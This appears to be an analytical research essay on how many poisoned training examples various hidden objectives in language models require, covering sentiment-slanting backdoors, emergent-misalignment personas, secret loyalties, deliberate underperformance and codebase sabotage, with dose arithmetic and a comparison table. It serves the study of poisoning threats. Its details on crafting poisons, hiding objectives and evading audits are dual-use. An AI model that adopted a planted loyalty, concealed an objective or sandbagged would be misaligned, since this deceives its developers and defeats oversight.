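Concealment also varies in difficulty. Leaving something out of a reply is easy to learn, as agents in the SilentCall experiments did with an extra tool call. Staying consistent over a long period is harder. Suppose a model reveals its objective in one of every 1,000 conversations where the objective comes into play. The chance that it stays hidden is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, over 10 such conversations, but only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, over 5,000. A broad objective comes into play more often than a narrow one, so it needs more reliable concealment.

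Let d₁ to d₄ be the number of poisons that each part would need on its own. If the parts don't help or hinder each other,

max(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) ≤ dose ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄.

The attack needs only as many poisons as its most demanding part if every poison can serve all four parts at once, and the sum of all four if each part needs its own poisons. With invented doses of 50, 200, 4,000 and 100, the attack would need between 4,000 and 4,350 poisons. One missing skill can therefore make an objective require many poisons even if the model has everything else.

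### Feelings about a familiar name

The hidden objective known to need the fewest poisons is a slant in what a model writes about a well-known subject. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model respond as if every question on a chosen topic ended with an instruction nobody had typed, such as one to describe Joe Biden negatively. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant built on Meta's Llama, on about 52,000 examples. When 52 of these were poisons, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%.

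They also ran the attack with 520 poisons on three topics. For comparison, they put the instruction directly in the prompts of the unpoisoned Alpaca and the OpenAI model that had written the poisons.

| Topic | Alpaca, no attack | Alpaca, instructed in the prompt | Alpaca after 520 poisons | Model that wrote the poisons, instructed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
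| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

Ten times as many poisons raised the rate of negative responses about Biden by only 4.5 percentage points. The poisons probably limited this rate, since the model that wrote them was negative about Biden only 44% of the time when instructed to be. Alpaca seems to have learned to be negative about as often as the poisons were, and 52 poisons produced most of the effect.

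Alpaca did much worse with only the instruction in its prompt than it did after poisoning. On a strict reading of the prompting test for latent capabilities, the poisons must have taught it something. But Alpaca could surely already write a critical sentence about a politician, and Yan and colleagues attribute the poor result to its limited ability to follow the instruction. Alpaca also needed no separate training to conceal the bias. Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to spot in its answers without consulting other sources, because the text was so fluent.

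In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used far less revealing poisons to make models favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They instructed one model to favour the target, had it write short answers to everyday requests, and discarded any answer with a detectable reference to the target. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country.

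The results varied widely, even though all the models had surely learned the names before the attack. After training on 20,000 poisons, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B 6%. For Catholicism, the rates were 12% for Qwen, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma. Models trained on clean answers named neither. In a wider test with 10,000 poisons for each of 30 public figures, the attack changed the answers for many of them. It tended to work better for figures a model already favored, but this pattern was weak and became noisy in the largest model.

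These numbers are much higher than 52, although both attacks planted an attitude to a familiar name. Yan and colleagues' poisons discussed the topic openly, whereas each poison in Phantom Transfer contained only a faint hint, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisons. A latent behaviour can therefore require many poisons when each one gives little evidence of what the attacker wants. Phantom Transfer is the triggerless attack mentioned earlier, whose success depended on the poisoned share of the data. It worked as well with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisons and 6,000 clean examples.

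Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate certain wording and framing with particular people and institutions, and that the poisons exploit these associations. This would be an unusual kind of unlocking, and would help to explain why answers to open-ended requests worked better than answers to more constrained ones, which leave less room for such wording. The suggestion fits less well with what happened when the researchers produced the favourable answers by adjusting a model's internal activations instead of instructing it. Those answers praised the target openly, yet usually had less effect on the models trained on them.

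Naming a favourite is also a very limited objective, because a model can prefer the United Kingdom to other countries without ever acting on its behalf.

### Personas that come complete

A few experiments have produced much broader changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general questions unrelated to programming. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused it. The educational version also contained flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The models more likely picked up on what sort of assistant would supply insecure code without a good reason.

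*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a later paper by Betley and another group of colleagues, used much smaller datasets. One consisted of 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography but did not individually identify him. A model fine-tuned on them adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Another dataset showed the title character's benevolent goals in the second *Terminator* film. When the researchers told a model trained on it that the year was 1984, the model switched to the character's murderous goals from the first film, which the dataset had never shown.

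Personas can make a complex objective cheap because their traits come in a bundle. In the mixture picture, a single learned behaviour Pₖ can cover a person's opinions, manner and aims. Suppose a persona starts at odds of one to a million, and each poison is twice as likely under that persona as under the alternatives. After n poisons the odds are

2ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000,

so 27 poisons raise the persona's probability above 99%. If the persona has 500 traits and the attacker had to plant each one separately with 27 poisons, the total would be 13,500. Real models are not ideal Bayesian learners, so the actual numbers will differ, but the saving comes from the structure of what the model already knows. In the hidden-objective example, a persona could supply the goal, the habits and the secrecy together.

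An attacker needs fewer poisons only for personas the model already learned in pretraining, and gets all of a persona's traits, including unwanted ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned 8 models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also point out that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. A modest dataset may be enough to make a model generally malicious, but an attacker who wants a particular kind of malice can't rely on the same method.

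It is also unclear how durable such a persona is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of this came from differences in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models into and out of misalignment. A persona that a few examples can elicit may therefore be easy to remove in later training.

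### Objectives that took more training

Also in 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective so that teams of auditors could try to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed was rated highly by reward models, the systems that score responses during reinforcement learning. The researchers made up the preferences they attributed to these reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, so no model could have learned them from ordinary text.

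They planted the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents, written by a language model, that presented the invented preferences as fact. They then trained it to act on some of those preferences. The finished model also acted on others that appeared only in the documents.

The synthetic documents served the same purpose as the rule-stating documents in Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors, but they had to convey many more facts. The need for a whole corpus fits the hypothesis, because the model lacked the knowledge at the centre of its objective. It is much weaker evidence about an objective that serves a famous politician or company. Marks and colleagues also wanted a convincing test case for the auditors and had little reason to limit the data, so the amount they used doesn't show how much was needed.

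Doubts about more ambitious objectives rest mostly on argument. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026) accepts that poison in pretraining data can plant basic backdoors, but considers it unclear whether such poison can instil sophisticated loyalties. Those loyalties may require precise changes in behaviour, and an attacker who scatters text on the web can't control whether it gets through the filters, ends up in the training set or has the intended effect. This is a reason to expect that an attacker would need more poisons in pretraining than in fine-tuning, where an insider could choose the examples, but it doesn't indicate how many more.

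Banerjee and Aarne also argue that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same method of attack could produce either. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but might acquire them soon. If they are right, a sophisticated loyalty could come to need fewer poisons without any improvement in the attack, because the developer's own training would supply the missing skills.

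The post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* leaves open whether more sophisticated objectives need more poison. One reader objected that the question confuses the attack with the model, since no amount of poison will make a model scheme if it is incapable of scheming. In principle, enough poison could, because training data can teach skills. But a model that can't plan ahead would probably need so many examples of planning that it would hardly make sense to call them poison.

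### Does loyalty need varied demonstrations?

Contributors to AI safety forums have debated how much poisoned data it would take to make a model loyal to a principal. Some argue that it could take a lot, because a poison showing a situation and a response mainly teaches the model what to do in situations of that kind. A loyal model has to serve its principal in situations the attacker didn't foresee, so the poisons must vary enough for the principal's interests to explain them better than a collection of separate habits would.

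How much depends on whether the model can combine what it learns. Suppose an attacker cares about 20 kinds of task, 10 kinds of opening and 5 levels of risk, and each thing the model has to learn takes 30 poisons. If it has to learn every combination separately, the attack takes

20 × 10 × 5 × 30 = 30,000 poisons.

If it can learn tasks, openings and risks one at a time and put them together itself, the attack takes

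(20 + 10 + 5) × 30 = 1,050 poisons.

The opposing side thinks even the smaller figure may be too high. A capable model has learned who the well-known principals are, what they want and how a covert supporter behaves, since its pretraining text is full of propagandists, paid promoters and employees who quietly work for someone else. A prompt might be enough to make the model play such a part, which would suggest that the poisons only have to elicit a familiar behavior and specify whom the model should support.

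However, a prompt states the goal in every conversation, whereas a poisoned model has to keep pursuing it without being reminded. Imitating a famous person may also be easier than weighing opportunities and risks on someone's behalf. The Alpaca results weaken the point about prompts a little, since 520 poisons slanted the answers more than an explicit instruction did. But slanting an answer requires no planning, so those results don't show whether poisoning would also be more effective than an instruction at making a model pursue a strategy.

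The most direct comparison supports the higher estimates. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty that held when poisons made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the fine-tuning data. Each model was exposed to poisons about 48,000 times, whereas a fixed-trigger backdoor in a matching setup needed fewer than 1,000 examples. But because the number of exposures was the same in all three runs, we can't tell from them whether far fewer would have been enough.

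Poisoned reasoning traces might reduce the need for variety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on examples that include it. A poisoned example would show the model considering what serves the principal before deciding what to do. The model might learn to decide the same way on new tasks, so the attacker wouldn't have to cover each one. Hu and colleagues planted a command far more effectively with documents stating a rule than with demonstrations, which gives the idea some indirect support.

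This route probably depends on fine-tuning, because the attacker can write any reasoning into the training examples. Reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that the model produces itself, and a clean model is unlikely to start producing reasoning about the principal's interests. The model might also learn to imitate the wording without adopting the goal. A researcher could check this by testing the model on cases that resemble the poisons but in which acting would harm the principal. A model that has adopted the goal should not act in these cases, while one that has learned only the wording would. Until someone compares the number of poisons needed with and without reasoning traces, it remains a conjecture that the traces reduce that number.

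A loyalty might also generalise in ways the attacker did not intend. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model trained to serve one dictator that ends up supporting authoritarian governments in general. An attacker could correct this with extra poisoned examples, which would raise the number needed. The post finds little evidence so far that the problem would stop an attacker, but the existing evidence comes from simple preferences and narrow loyalties, which have fewer ways to generalise wrongly.

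### Seven objectives compared

The table applies the four-part test to seven objectives, assuming a capable assistant and a well-known principal. "Inference" marks forecasts for which no experiment has measured a dose.

| Objective | What the model may lack | Likely side | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a named company or party | Nothing | Unlocking | Yan and colleagues; Draganov and colleagues | High |
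| Agreeing with a named person | Nothing, if the person's views are public | Unlocking | Inference, from a deployed model that looked up one person's views | Moderate |
| Deliberate underperformance | A sense of how badly to do | Mostly unlocking | Inference, from password-locked models | Moderate |
| Broadly malicious persona | Nothing | Unlocking | Emergent misalignment; weird generalisation | High for the side, low for the dose |
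| Loyalty confined to set situations | A clear boundary around those situations | Mostly unlocking, with a costly link | Lamerton and Roger | Moderate |
| Loyalty pursued in unforeseen situations | Judgement about openings and risks | Teaching, unless the model is already a good strategist | Inference, from the debate on loyalty data | Low |
| Sabotage fitted to each codebase | The ability to choose a flaw for a purpose | Teaching in weaker models, unlocking in stronger ones | Inference, from studies of flawed code | Low |

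Agreeing with a named person is similar to favouring one, but the model also has to know the person's opinion on each question. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This suggests that a model can find and use the opinions it needs. The example doesn't establish that anyone planted the behaviour, or how much data that would take, so it isn't evidence about poisoning.

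The password-locked models are a precedent for deliberate underperformance, but they had a weaker model's answers to imitate. Choosing which mistakes to make is harder. A model that can solve 90% of a set of problems has to spoil a third of its correct answers to score 60%, and failing the easiest problems while solving the hardest would look odd. So although the ability to answer wrongly is surely latent, the model may have to learn how to produce a believable pattern of mistakes.

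An attacker who wants a loyalty to appear only in certain situations must teach the model which situations those are, and clean data can help. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists this effect of clean data, which Clarke and colleagues measured, among the building blocks of more ambitious attacks. Training that the attacker doesn't control may still change where the loyalty appears. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that when a later round of fine-tuning taught a behaviour under a particular prompt opening, an earlier round could make that behaviour spread more widely to other contexts, even if the two rounds trained different behaviours. The number of contrasting examples an attacker needs might therefore depend on the model's training history.

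The number of poisons needed is hardest to predict for loyalty in unforeseen situations. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an extreme form, in which a model always pursues a hidden goal with its full strategic awareness and needs no password to trigger it. Every part of this objective is demanding. Without a rare trigger, the number of poisons needed could also grow with the amount of clean data, as in Phantom Transfer. But the clean examples that counteract the loyalty would mostly be honest advice about the principal, so the number might grow slowly for a little-known company and faster for a major government.

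Teaching a model to fit sabotage to each codebase would take most of the poisons, as with the clinic's software. If the sabotage also served a loyalty, the model would need to know which programs to target. A list of targets would require it to learn only a few more facts. Without a list, it would have to infer from the code who uses a program and whether damaging it would help the principal, and an error in either judgement could harm the principal instead.
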